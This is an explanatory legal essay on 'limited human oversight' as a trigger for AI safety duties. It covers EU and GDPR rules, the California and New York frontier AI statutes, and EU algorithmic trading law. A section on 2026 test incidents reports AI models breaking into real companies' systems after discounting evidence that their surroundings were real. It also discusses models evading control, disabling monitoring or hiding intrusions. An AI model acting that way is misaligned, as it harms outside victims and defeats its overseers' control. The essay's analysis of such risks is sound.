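# "Limited human oversight" as a legal trigger for AI safety duties

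## What a trigger based on human oversight is

In law, a trigger is the fact that makes a duty apply. Triggers for safety duties in laws on automated systems can include the job a system does, the computing power used to build it, or the size of the company behind it. In a smaller group of laws, the trigger is limited human oversight. Under these laws, a duty applies, or a harm counts as one the law addresses, because no person was sufficiently involved in what the system did. Human oversight means a person's ability to understand, check, correct or stop what a system does, and their practice of doing so.

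A law can also require human oversight, rather than use limited oversight as a trigger for other duties. *Article 14* of the AI Act, the European Union's general statute on artificial intelligence, requires companies that build "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. People must be able to disregard or reverse an output and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the rules for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems that form part of products. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use, for instance in education or the administration of justice. A company that assigns more supervisors to such a system therefore comes closer to complying with the Act, but the Act generally still applies.

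Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, restricts significant decisions about people "based solely on automated processing". It covers a bank whose software refuses loans with nobody involved, but generally not one whose loan officers weigh the software's advice and decide for themselves. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, observe that many readers treat the same article as a demand to put a human into the decision. The two readings are compatible, because a bank that adds a loan officer both meets the demand and leaves the article's scope. Much of the difficulty with this kind of trigger comes from how little that loan officer may have to do.

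The distinction matters because a vague trigger leaves a company and its regulator arguing over whether the law applies at all. If only the duty is vague, the regulator can clearly ask about oversight, and they argue over how much is enough. Meeting the duty also does not settle whether the trigger applies. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) notes that Article 14 requires a human who is able to override the system but does not require one to be present. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds a further gap, which is that the builder must design oversight measures but the business using the system has only a limited obligation to put them into practice. A system may therefore satisfy Article 14 in its design and still act for long stretches without anyone approving what it does, which is the situation an oversight trigger is meant to identify.

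### Agents, autonomy and capability

AI agents raise the question most sharply. These are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps by taking actions through software or machines, such as searching the web, editing files or making payments. There is no standard definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares how two leading developers describe them. OpenAI's agents "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition centres on language models that direct their own processes and use of tools.

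Gardhouse and colleagues adopt a definition that is awkward for a drafter, in which agents pursue complex goals "with only limited human oversight". If limited oversight is part of what makes something an agent, then a law on agents that operate under limited oversight covers every agent, and the oversight condition excludes none. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), avoids this problem by describing agents by their planning and action over several steps and treating human involvement as something that varies between agents.

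Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person deciding, approving or intervening. Capability is how much it can do, and how well. A system can have much of one and little of the other. In 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude run a small office vending machine, choosing the stock and setting the prices. Gardhouse and colleagues recount that Claude sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and once proposed to deliver products in person. Claude had considerable autonomy but, at the time, not much commercial ability. A far stronger model that only drafts computer code for an engineer to read and run has great capability but hardly any autonomy.

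IMDA also treats the agent's "action-space", the range of actions it has permission to take, as a separate variable. Claude's losses were trivial largely because it controlled only a vending machine. An agent with the same freedom to act could do more harm if it had access to a company's bank account or customer database, but a trigger worded only in terms of oversight does not distinguish between the two.

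### Approving, monitoring and looking back

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual terms for how people supervise a system. A human is "in the loop" when approving each decision, "on the loop" when monitoring and intervening on exceptions, and "over the loop" when setting objectives and reviewing results in aggregate. These terms are loose, and Baum and Laux replace the first two with a causal distinction based on what happens if the person does nothing. An action that needs approval never takes effect without it, while a monitored action goes ahead unless the monitor steps in. Someone who reads the logs a week later can change how the system behaves in the future but can't stop a payment that has already gone out.

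These positions depend on whether a decision has taken effect, not on how much time has passed. If a company holds a day's decisions until an evening review, the reviewer still acts in time on Baum and Laux's account, because none of the decisions has taken effect. The same person can also be in different positions for different actions of one system. Baum and Laux imagine a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could react. Calling the whole car supervised or unsupervised makes no sense, so a legal threshold has to specify which action the oversight covers.

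Baum and Laux conclude that a well-prepared monitor may protect people better than a perfunctory approver, so the positions are not a ranking of safety with approval at the top. A person who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without looking, is a gate in the causal sense but provides only nominal review, which exists on paper but rarely changes, or could not change, the result. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) add in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that the capacity to intervene depends on understanding enough to recognise a problem and having enough control to act on it. They warn that an organisation creates an illusion of human control when it gives staff the responsibility without the means.

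### Why lawmakers reach for this trigger

One reason is that when a system acts on its own, an error can spread before anyone can stop it. IMDA gives the example of a supply chain in which one agent invents an inventory figure and the agents downstream, taking it as true, reorder far too much or too little stock. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* reports that agents' greater autonomy makes it harder for humans to intervene before failures cause harm. The usual emergency tools are of limited help. Gardhouse and colleagues note that an automatic kill-switch works only if somebody has specified in advance which events should set it off, and a rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to, which an irreversible action may not leave.

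The other reason is that much regulation rests on the assumption that a machine affects the world through a human user, who can notice that something is wrong and stop. Without that user, nobody is there to use their judgment to prevent harm. Gaube and colleagues describe human oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard, and on that view it is natural for a legislature to require other safeguards where this one is missing.

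One weakness of this argument is that it assumes the person would have helped. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2019 experiment in which Green and Chen gave participants pretrial case files, with and without an algorithmic risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate. In some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them because participants anchored on the number, so the algorithm's pattern carried over into the decisions even though a human made every one.

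Some tasks are also safer without a human involved. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) would require human approval for restoring service after an infrastructure failure, where a mistake could do major harm. But it would leave the millisecond balancing of loads on a power grid to machines, within preset safety limits, because people are too slow to prevent a cascading failure. Limited oversight is therefore some evidence of danger, but the strength of that evidence varies by task.

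A trigger that applies whenever human oversight is less than continuous could also cover most agents in commercial use, including harmless ones. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows becomes "impractical at scale". If so, commercial agents will normally be lightly supervised.

### Where "meaningful" comes from

Statutes and guidance almost always attach an adjective to "oversight", most often "meaningful". This usage comes from arms control. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) reports that the campaign group Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on autonomy in British weapon systems. (The group is named after a treaty provision on new weapons and is unrelated to the AI Act.) According to *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), the term arose from a fear that fully autonomous weapons could operate over a wide area for long periods with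 no recourse to a human supervisor.

Supporters and critics of autonomous weapons agreed on the phrase, probably because each side could interpret the adjective in its own way. In 2018 the United Nations expert group on such weapons still thought the concept needed to be "further elaborated and clarified", as quoted in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021). Diplomats can leave a concept unsettled for years, but a company must decide by a certain date whether a statute applies to it.

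The word "limited" prevents a token human from counting as oversight. American lawmakers used similar wording early on. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, reproduces the definition of artificial intelligence in the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019, which includes systems that perform tasks "under varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight". Such wording becomes hard to apply only when a duty depends on it. Little depended on "significant" in that definition, because the same sentence also covers any system that can learn from experience and improve when exposed to data, and four alternative definitions follow it.

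### Four tests

Whether such wording is workable depends on what one expects of a trigger. Four questions cover most of it:

1. Can a company tell in advance whether the rule covers it?
2. Can an outsider check?
3. Can a company avoid the rule cheaply?
4. Does the rule track danger?

They draw largely on *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), which defends a rival trigger, the amount of computation used to train a model. That case is a useful comparison because training computation does well on exactly the points where oversight looks doubtful.

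People must be able to tell in advance whether a law applies to them, a requirement that is partly constitutional. Schuett traces it to the EU principle of legal certainty and to the American vagueness doctrine, under which a statute is invalid if people of ordinary intelligence "must necessarily guess at its meaning". A developer can estimate a model's training computation before training begins, but human oversight depends on how the model is used. It may differ between two customers who run identical software, or change within a single office when a reviewer leaves and is not replaced.

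*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) proposes that each element of a legal definition correspond to something observable or documentable, so that authorities can apply it without deep technical expertise. Heim and Koessler argue that companies that rent out computing power can confirm how much of it a developer used without disclosing the developer's secrets. A human overseer's approval also leaves a record, but there is usually no record of how much attention the overseer paid before approving.

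Avoiding a trigger can serve the rule's purpose. A developer who stays under a computation threshold by training a smaller model generally ends up with a less capable model and, on Heim and Koessler's argument, a less risky one. Hiring competent reviewers to escape an oversight trigger would also serve that purpose. Avoidance is a problem when a company cheaply assigns an employee to click through a queue without proper review, because this changes the company's legal position but does not reduce the danger.

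Limited human oversight is an imperfect proxy for danger. Schuett distinguishes over-inclusive definitions, which cover cases that don't need regulation, from under-inclusive ones, which miss cases that do. An oversight trigger could make both errors. It could cover a spam filter that deletes messages all day with nobody watching, yet miss a chatbot that coaches someone through building a weapon, because a human is involved at every step. Training computation is also an imperfect proxy, and Heim and Koessler recommend it only as an initial filter, followed by closer evaluation.

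A rule that does better on some of the four questions tends to do worse on others. A rule that counts any logged approval as oversight is easy to predict and check, but just as easy to avoid. Requiring "meaningful" oversight makes the rule harder to avoid and ties it more closely to the danger, but makes its application less certain.

### Three uses in law

How much each question matters depends on where in a statute the idea of limited oversight appears. It may be part of the definition of a harm, as in California's 2025 statute on frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose AI models). Computing power and revenue determine who owes that statute's main duties. The phrase "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", as quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), helps define one of the risks those duties address. A developer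 therefore need not classify its oversight to learn whether the statute binds it, but the wording affects which risks it must assess and which events it must report after an incident.

A rule may instead apply only when human oversight is limited, as with the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions. The company must then know before deploying the system whether its oversight counts as limited, and an unclear threshold causes it the most difficulty in this case.

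Human review may instead be a ground for exemption. American law regulates much medical software as a device but excludes certain programs that advise clinicians, provided among other things that the clinician can independently review the basis for the advice. In clear cases, an exemption gives the same result as a condition of coverage. The results can differ when nobody can establish how carefully the reviewer looked. Whoever wants to apply a law usually has to show that its conditions of coverage are met, so the law tends not to cover a system when this is in doubt. But whoever claims an exemption usually has to prove it, so the same system stays covered.

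## Writing it into frontier AI law: California and New York

Between February 2024 and September 2025, California legislators tried four wordings for harm that an AI model causes without a person in charge. New York's legislature used a fifth before amending its law to follow California's. In both states the wording helps define a harm, and other tests decide which companies the law covers. The committee papers record the changes with little explanation, so anyone interpreting the final phrase has to rely mostly on the text and the drafts it replaced.

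### From "autonomously" to "no meaningful"

The first wording appeared in SB 1047, a bill on the most powerful AI models that Senator Scott Wiener introduced on 7 February 2024. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as the bill was then called, listed several "hazardous capabilities". One concerned a model that "autonomously engages" in acts that would be crimes under the Penal Code if a human committed them, with damage of $500 million or more. The bill did not define "autonomously". The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, repeated the word in its summary but gave more attention to the definition of AI. It quoted advice from the Congressional Research Service that a definition should be broad enough to last, yet narrow enough to make clear whom the law affects.

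The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), dated 18 June, proposed amendments that kept the word "autonomously", added mass casualties to the harm covered, and confined the crimes to serious or violent felonies. The amendments also cut back an exemption for harms that would have been about as easy to cause without the model. The committee feared that this exemption might cover a stabbing spree by an autonomous robot, because the robot's creator could have stabbed people just as easily without it.

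Both houses passed the final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) at the end of August. It covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acted "with limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The model's conduct also had to cause death, great bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property, and to amount, if a human committed it, to a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The legislature added the oversight phrase after the June draft and no later than 22 August, when it last amended the bill.

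The closest thing to a reason is Wiener's promise, in the June analysis, to bring various terms into line with industry standards "without affecting the overall impact of the bill". If the new phrase was one of those changes, the drafters probably meant it as a more concrete way of saying "autonomously". Commentary from the time fits this reading. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for one of the bill's sponsors, goes through the August amendments without mentioning the phrase. thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047* quotes the amended definition in full and then summarises this part of it as harm "done autonomously".

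Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection later reproduced passages of his veto message. In them, he objected to regulating models by size and cost without considering whether a system worked in a high-risk environment or made critical decisions, and he did not mention the oversight phrase.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, mainly requires developers to disclose how they manage risk. The 8 July 2025 version, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed that month, shortened SB 1047's phrase to "limited human intervention". It listed the capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack" separately, with no condition about human involvement. The 5 September version changed the phrase to "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", restoring SB 1047's three nouns, and applied the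 same condition to cyberattacks. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

According to the committee's September analysis, amendments had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", partly by refining definitions. The analysis gives no specific reason for the new adjective. Both analyses defend the list of harms by pointing out that frontier models can operate with "minimal or no human prompting", and so can commit crimes or evade control in ways that earlier technology could not. The same sentence accompanies both wordings, so it cannot explain the change. Prompting also differs from oversight, since a person can prompt an agent once and then ignore it, or closely supervise an agent that starts work without a prompt.

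New York's legislature had already used the word "meaningful" in the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act), which it passed in June 2025. The act defined "critical harm" partly by a model acting with "no meaningful human intervention". The harm had to reach 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, and the conduct had to be criminal in much the same sense as in SB 1047. California's final phrase seems to combine SB 1047's three nouns with New York's "meaningful", although the committee names only SB 1047, the EU AI Act and a California expert report as inspirations for the bill.

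Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature, and signed the amendment containing them on 27 March 2026. The amendment replaced much of the June text with provisions modelled on SB 53, including California's concept of catastrophic risk. Hochul said the aim was to build on California's framework and give the two states a common benchmark.

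| Date | Text | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February 2024 | SB 1047 as introduced | "autonomously engages" |
| August 2024 | SB 1047 as passed, later vetoed | "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" |
| June 2025 | RAISE Act as passed | "no meaningful human intervention" |
| 8 July 2025 | SB 53, earlier version | "limited human intervention" |
| 5 September 2025 | SB 53, final version | "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" |
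| 27 March 2026 | RAISE Act as amended | modelled on SB 53 |

### How the phrase works in SB 53

Coverage under SB 53 depends on computation and revenue. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. (The merits of such thresholds are a separate matter.)

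The phrase becomes relevant when a covered developer works out what counts as a "catastrophic risk". As the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection sets out the definition, it has four parts:

1. The risk is foreseeable and material.
2. The developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model would materially contribute to the harm.
3. A single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or costs over $1 billion in lost or damaged property.
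4. In that incident the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, engages in certain conduct with no meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

The conduct in the fourth part must be a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. This list is much shorter than the one in SB 1047, which covered any crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The new list does not name arson, for instance. The bill also does not count a fall in the value of equity as damage to property, so the definition would exclude a $2 billion loss in a company's market value caused by an unsupervised trading agent.

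Suppose a company lets an agent run its payments, and the agent, unsupervised, tricks a bank into releasing $1.2 billion. This is theft by false pretense on a sufficient scale and without human supervision, so a foreseeable and material risk of such an event is a catastrophic risk. If the agent instead takes $1,000 from each of 1.2 million people over a year, the total is the same, but it may not arise from "a single incident". The July version would have covered this case more easily, because it also included a "scheme, or course of conduct". Unsupervised agents are well suited to this kind of harm, where no single transaction is large enough to attract attention.

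Several duties depend on the definition. A large frontier developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and must summarise its assessments when it releases a new model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. All frontier developers must report certain incidents and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million.

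For a developer assessing risk in advance, the oversight phrase probably excludes very little. A general-purpose model has many users, and some of them will foreseeably run it unattended. Good supervision inside the developer's offices doesn't remove that risk. The phrase matters more after an event, when someone has to establish how closely a person was watching a particular act.

California makes limited oversight a condition for only one of the three types of danger. The clause on evading control has no such condition, so it can apply even if an engineer is watching and trying to stop a model as it disables its monitoring software. The weapons clause has no such condition either, so it covers a chatbot that coaches a person through building a weapon.

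### What "limited" covers that "no meaningful" does not

Both phrases cover an agent that nobody supervises, and probably also one that gets only nominal review. They differ over supervision that is real but partial. If a competent employee watches an agent's activity for half of each working day, understands it, and can stop it, oversight is limited in the ordinary sense of the word, but it is hard to call this "no meaningful oversight".

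The answer may depend on what the phrase describes. SB 53 refers to a model "engaging in conduct" with no meaningful oversight, so the phrase most naturally describes oversight of the harmful conduct itself, not of the system in general. If the agent steals during the unwatched half of the day, the clause can apply even though the company supervised the agent reasonably well overall. The clause may not apply if the employee is watching and misses the theft, though the victims lose just as much. If the phrase covered oversight of the system as a whole, both thefts would be treated the same way.

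The change of adjective also affects how the three nouns combine. "No meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" ordinarily means that all three are absent, so the clause doesn't apply if any one of them is meaningfully present. "Limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" can mean that a shortage of any one is enough for the clause to apply. If a security analyst watches an agent's entire attack on screen and never steps in, there is supervision but no intervention. SB 1047's wording could cover the attack because intervention was limited. The July version of SB 53 mentioned only intervention, so it would cover the attack more clearly if it applied that condition to cyberattacks. The final version of SB 53 may not cover it.

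A court could avoid this result by holding that watching without acting is not "meaningful". But a good supervisor often has no reason to intervene, and under that reading their supervision would not count. It would be better to ask whether the analyst would have noticed a problem and could have stopped it, though nothing in the text directs a court to do so.

"No meaningful" oversight is a narrower test than "limited" oversight and fits a statute about catastrophes reasonably well, but it is harder to apply. Someone deciding whether oversight was limited can start from countable facts, such as how many actions a person reviewed, and then argue about the cut-off. Deciding whether oversight was meaningful also requires judging the reviewer's attention and competence.

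### Whose oversight counts

The phrase requires a human but does not specify which one. At least three people could qualify: an employee of the developer, the customer using the model, and an attacker who has turned it against someone else.

The oversight clause does not specify whose oversight counts, which suggests that any human's may. The drafters could name the relevant people when they wanted to, since the clause on evading control refers expressly to the "frontier developer or user". If only the developer's oversight counted, the condition would exclude almost nothing that customers do with a model, because no developer has staff watching each session.

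That reading is awkward because "any human" includes criminals. A gang that uses a frontier model to attack a power grid, choosing each target and checking each step, is closely supervising the model's conduct. The attack might do $2 billion of damage and still fall outside the oversight clause. The gang's skill and close oversight may even make the attack worse.

The drafting history still supports this reading. The July version covered assisting in a cyberattack, regardless of who directed it, and SB 1047 covered giving precise instructions for an attack on critical infrastructure. The legislature therefore had language that included attacks directed by people, and it left that language out of the September version. A plausible policy reason is that a person who directs an attack commits a crime under existing law, while an attack that no person directs may leave nobody who is clearly guilty.

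The opposing argument is that "oversight" in a safety statute means a safeguard, which an attacker does not provide. A court taking this view would count only people who were trying to keep the model's conduct lawful, or at least had some responsibility for doing so. The committee's account of the danger supports this argument because it describes AI as lowering the technical barriers for malicious attackers. But the court would have to read into the statute a qualification that the drafters did not write.

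The case is easier when a person orders an attack and leaves the agent to run it. Oversight, intervention and supervision all describe things a person does during the conduct, or at least while the person can still change it, and the order comes before the conduct. Someone who types an instruction and goes to bed cannot notice when the agent moves from the intended target to a hospital. On the better reading, that person exercises no meaningful oversight, and the clause applies.

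SB 1047 offers some support for this. Its separate definition of a safety incident covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". The drafters evidently thought a model could act autonomously even at someone's request, since otherwise they would not have needed to add "other than at the request of a user". SB 53 does not repeat that definition, so this evidence is only indirect.

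An attacker might also check in every few hours to read a progress report and pick the next target, which is more oversight than going to bed and less than approving every step. This is probably the most realistic arrangement for a long operation, and the statute gives the least guidance on it. If any human's oversight counts, the developer has a reason to argue that the person who misused its model was diligent enough for the check-ins to be meaningful, because the event would then fall outside the clause.

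### The test incidents of 2026

Incidents in 2026 can be used to test the definition. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and Meta and Google confirmed that some of their models had also entered other companies' systems during tests. Anthropic's September assessment of four such incidents gives the fullest account. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

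This analysis assumes that each model was trained with more than 10^26 operations, which may not be true of every model tested. Breaking into a real company's systems is a cyberattack in the ordinary sense, and SB 53 does not appear to require that the model knew the target was real. The test of whether something would be a crime "if the conduct had been committed by a human" applies to murder, assault, extortion and theft, but not to cyberattacks.

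The oversight element is more difficult. People designed the tests, set the tasks and presumably had some means of stopping them. If nobody looked at what the models were doing until afterwards, there was no oversight of the intrusions. If testers did follow the models' actions, they may still have believed that the targets were simulated, in which case they would have seen a successful break-in as the test working properly. Gaube and colleagues point out that intervention depends on recognising a problem, which suggests that such supervision was not meaningful for the real victims. A developer could reply that competent staff were present with a stop button and made a mistake of fact, and the phrase is compatible with either answer.

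The incidents were not catastrophes under SB 53, regardless of how the testers supervised them, because nothing in these accounts suggests harm near 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage. They are still evidence about risk, because a developer that has seen its model attack a real company by accident would struggle to argue that a larger unsupervised attack is unforeseeable.

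It is also doubtful whether the clause on evading control applies here. A model that uses a connection someone left open by mistake has gone beyond the limits its developer intended, but "evading" suggests getting around a control that was in place. The harm threshold applies to this clause too.

SB 53's duty to report incidents has its own definition, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection divides into four kinds of "critical safety incident". The facts that Anthropic disclosed do not seem to fit any of them:

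- Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their modification or removal, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The intrusions were into other organisations' systems.
- Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised requires harm on the scale already described.
- Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury.
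- Deception by a model counts if the model uses it against the developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Anthropic found no concealment.

The last category excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception. A cybersecurity test is not obviously one of these, so a model that hid an intrusion from its testers might have caused a reportable incident.

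Earlier drafts would have come closer to requiring a report. According to a summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the July version of SB 53 also counted loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property", with no minimum amount, so the cost of repairing a victim's systems might have been enough. The California Legislature went further in SB 1047, which listed as a safety incident any "critical failure of technical or administrative controls" that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. A test environment accidentally connected to the internet could well have qualified. New York's June 2025 text had a similar list, but the amended Act follows California's approach and was not yet in force when the incidents occurred.

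No filing about these incidents has come to light, but an outsider could not easily tell whether a company has filed a report, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish only anonymised and aggregated information, starting with a report due by 1 January 2027. If an incident qualifies, the developer must report it within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

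### Who could settle the meaning

No court or regulator is known to have interpreted "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in either state's law. A court may not have to do so soon in California, because few events will reach the harm thresholds and SB 53 protects a developer's statements about catastrophic risk if they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that adopts and explains a defensible reading of the phrase is therefore unlikely to face a penalty for misleading anyone.

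SB 53 also gives state agencies little opportunity to clarify the phrase. The Department of Technology must recommend annual updates to the definitions that determine who is covered ("frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer"), but "catastrophic risk" is not one of them. The Office of Emergency Services can make rules designating federal laws or guidance that meet certain conditions, but this does not involve interpreting California's own definition.

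New York is better placed to clarify the trigger because the amended RAISE Act places an office for frontier AI, with power to make rules, in the state's Department of Financial Services. Before the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the department could propose a rule stating whose oversight counts and whether an instruction at the start is enough. For example, the rule could recognise oversight only where a person who is not directing the harmful conduct can understand it and stop it in time. An attacker would then not count as providing oversight, whether they supervised the system closely or gave it an instruction and left. The rule could also apply the test to oversight of the harmful act rather than to the system's supervision in general.

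The department could not use an interpretive rule to lower the harm thresholds or to make limited oversight a condition of coverage, because the statute fixes both. New York also normally allows 60 days for public comment on a proposed rule, so a rule proposed after the beginning of November 2026 could take effect by January only as an emergency measure. A later rule would still be useful. The two states' definitions are similar and the largest developers must comply with both laws, so many would probably adopt New York's reading in a single framework, even though it would not bind a California court.

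## Deciding whether human approval counts: algorithmic trading

EU financial law used similar wording before the frontier AI statutes did, and its regulators have had to decide what the words cover. MiFID II, the EU's main directive on securities markets, dates from 2014 and has applied since January 2018. It places extra duties on firms engaged in algorithmic trading, which it defines partly by "limited or no human intervention". Some firms require a trader to authorise every order their software prepares, so they need to know whether that approval takes them outside the definition.

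### From a matter of degree to a yes-or-no question

FIA (2015), a futures industry association, reproduces the full definition from Article 4(1)(39). Trading is algorithmic when a computer algorithm "automatically determines individual parameters of orders" with limited or no human intervention. The directive's examples of parameters are whether to place the order, when, at what price and in what quantity, and how to manage it afterwards. The definition excludes systems that only route orders to trading venues (exchanges and similar markets), process orders without determining any trading parameter, confirm orders, or handle completed trades.

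Read naturally, this requires both that an algorithm sets a parameter and that people intervene little or not at all. The definition of *algorithmic trading* in the handbook of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority lists these conditions separately, joined by "and". A firm whose software prices every order, but whose traders carefully check every price, would arguably satisfy only the first condition.

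Article 18 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2016) then removed the question of degree by treating a system as having no or limited human intervention if it "makes decisions at any of the stages of initiating, generating, routing or executing" orders. One automated decision at one stage is enough, however much people do at the others. The approach came from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which promotes consistent supervision by the national regulators. According to FIA, ESMA had advised the Commission in December 2014 that "no or limited human intervention" should cover any system making independent decisions at any stage.

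Article 18 lists routing among the stages, although the directive exempts systems that only route orders. In the regulation's recitals, which explain its provisions, the European Commission resolves this by not counting decisions that only select the trading venue. The Commission says it specified the definition for clarity, legal certainty and uniform application.

### Why approval makes no difference

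Article 18 does not mention approval. In a briefing published on 26 February, ESMA (2026) concludes that requiring a trader to authorise orders before they go to the market does not take a firm outside the definition of algorithmic trading, because the trader's intervention "does not negate the fact that a computer algorithm has determined individual parameters". A firm stays outside the definition only if people determine all the trading parameters themselves.

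The test is therefore who set the terms of the order, not who approved it. The trader in ESMA's example is fully "in the loop", but the classification would be the same without the trader's review.

This reasoning is incomplete, because an algorithm that sets the price satisfies the first of the two conditions, but that does not establish that human intervention was limited. Article 18 mostly resolves this, because a system that sets a price makes a decision at the stage of generating the order. A firm contesting the result would probably have to challenge Article 18 itself, by arguing that the Commission could specify the directive's conditions but could not make one of them redundant.

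The briefing is non-binding. National regulators do not have to follow it or explain why they depart from it, although ESMA encourages them to use it in authorisations, reviews and inspections. *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, advises firms to treat the briefing as a clear statement of what supervisors expect. A firm does not break the law by ignoring the briefing, but it may have to defend its own reading of the directive and Article 18 to its regulator.

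Disregarding approval also has a practical advantage. If approval counted, a regulator would have to find out whether the trader had examined the order or merely clicked, which is much harder than finding out which program set the price. The law on automated decisions about people has the same problem with nominal review.

### Four ways to buy the same shares

Suppose a firm wants to buy 50,000 shares in a company.

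In the first case, a program alerts a trader that the shares look cheap, and the trader decides to buy, chooses the price and quantity, and enters the order by hand. ESMA (2017) confirmed in a published answer that this is not algorithmic trading, provided that the execution is not algorithmic either. If the trader instead gives the order to a program that feeds it into the market over the afternoon, the trading is algorithmic.

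In the second case, the program proposes an order for 50,000 shares at €20.10, and the trader checks the news and market conditions before clicking to approve. This is algorithmic trading because the program set the price and quantity. It would still be algorithmic if the trader had chosen the quantity and the program had set only the price.

In the third case, the trader sets the terms and a simple router picks the exchange. Nobody reviews the router's choice, but this is not algorithmic trading because the definition disregards the choice of exchange.

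In the fourth case, the router also splits the order into 100 lots of 500 shares and decides when to send each one. ESMA (2022) confirmed that automated management of an order makes the trading algorithmic. ESMA's examples, quoted in The TRADE's *ESMA updates guidance on algorithmic trading*, include slicing orders before execution and redirecting unexecuted portions to other venues. The trader decided to buy and set the total number of shares and the maximum price, but the program set the size and timing of each lot.

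| Case | What the trader does | What the program sets | Algorithmic trading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Decides on the order and enters it | Nothing | No |
| Order priced by an algorithm | Checks and approves it | Price and quantity | Yes |
| Simple router | Sets the terms of the order | Venue | No |
| Router that splits orders | Sets the terms of the overall order | Venue, and size and timing of each lot | Yes |

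The amount of human attention does not predict the answer, because the trader who approved the algorithm's price may have studied the trade longer than the trader who used the simple router.

The line between an alert and an approved order is the least secure. Suppose the alert recommends 50,000 shares at €20.10 and the trader types those figures into a blank form. Under the 2017 answer, the program has only informed the trader. If the form arrives already filled in and the trader clicks to approve it, the program has determined the parameters. Yet the trader may have given both orders the same thought, or none. A regulator could respond that a trader who always copies the figures determines nothing, but it would then have to investigate how much attention the trader paid, which the test otherwise makes unnecessary. ESMA adds to the doubt by listing model-driven signals among the activities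 that can count as algorithmic trading, even where the signals only influence a later algorithm and execute nothing themselves.

It can also be hard to tell which firm is trading algorithmically when more than one handles an order. ESMA (2016) considers that a firm that only passes a client's order to another firm is not trading algorithmically, even if the second firm is. The 2026 briefing treats a firm that executes orders generated by another firm's algorithm as engaged in algorithmic trading. CMS finds it unclear how this would work in practice, or whether ESMA had only outsourced trading in mind.

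### The duties that follow

A firm that trades algorithmically must notify its home regulator and the regulators of the venues where it does so, and must describe its algorithms and controls to its home regulator on request. It does not need a licence for that reason alone, as ESMA (2021) explains in a review of the rules. The detailed duties are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016). The main ones are:

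- Before deploying or substantially updating an algorithm, the firm must test that it does not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly markets. It must do this away from live trading, and a person designated by senior management must authorise the deployment.
- The firm must set limits in advance on the number of instruments and venues an algorithm trades on, the size and number of its orders, and the positions it builds up.
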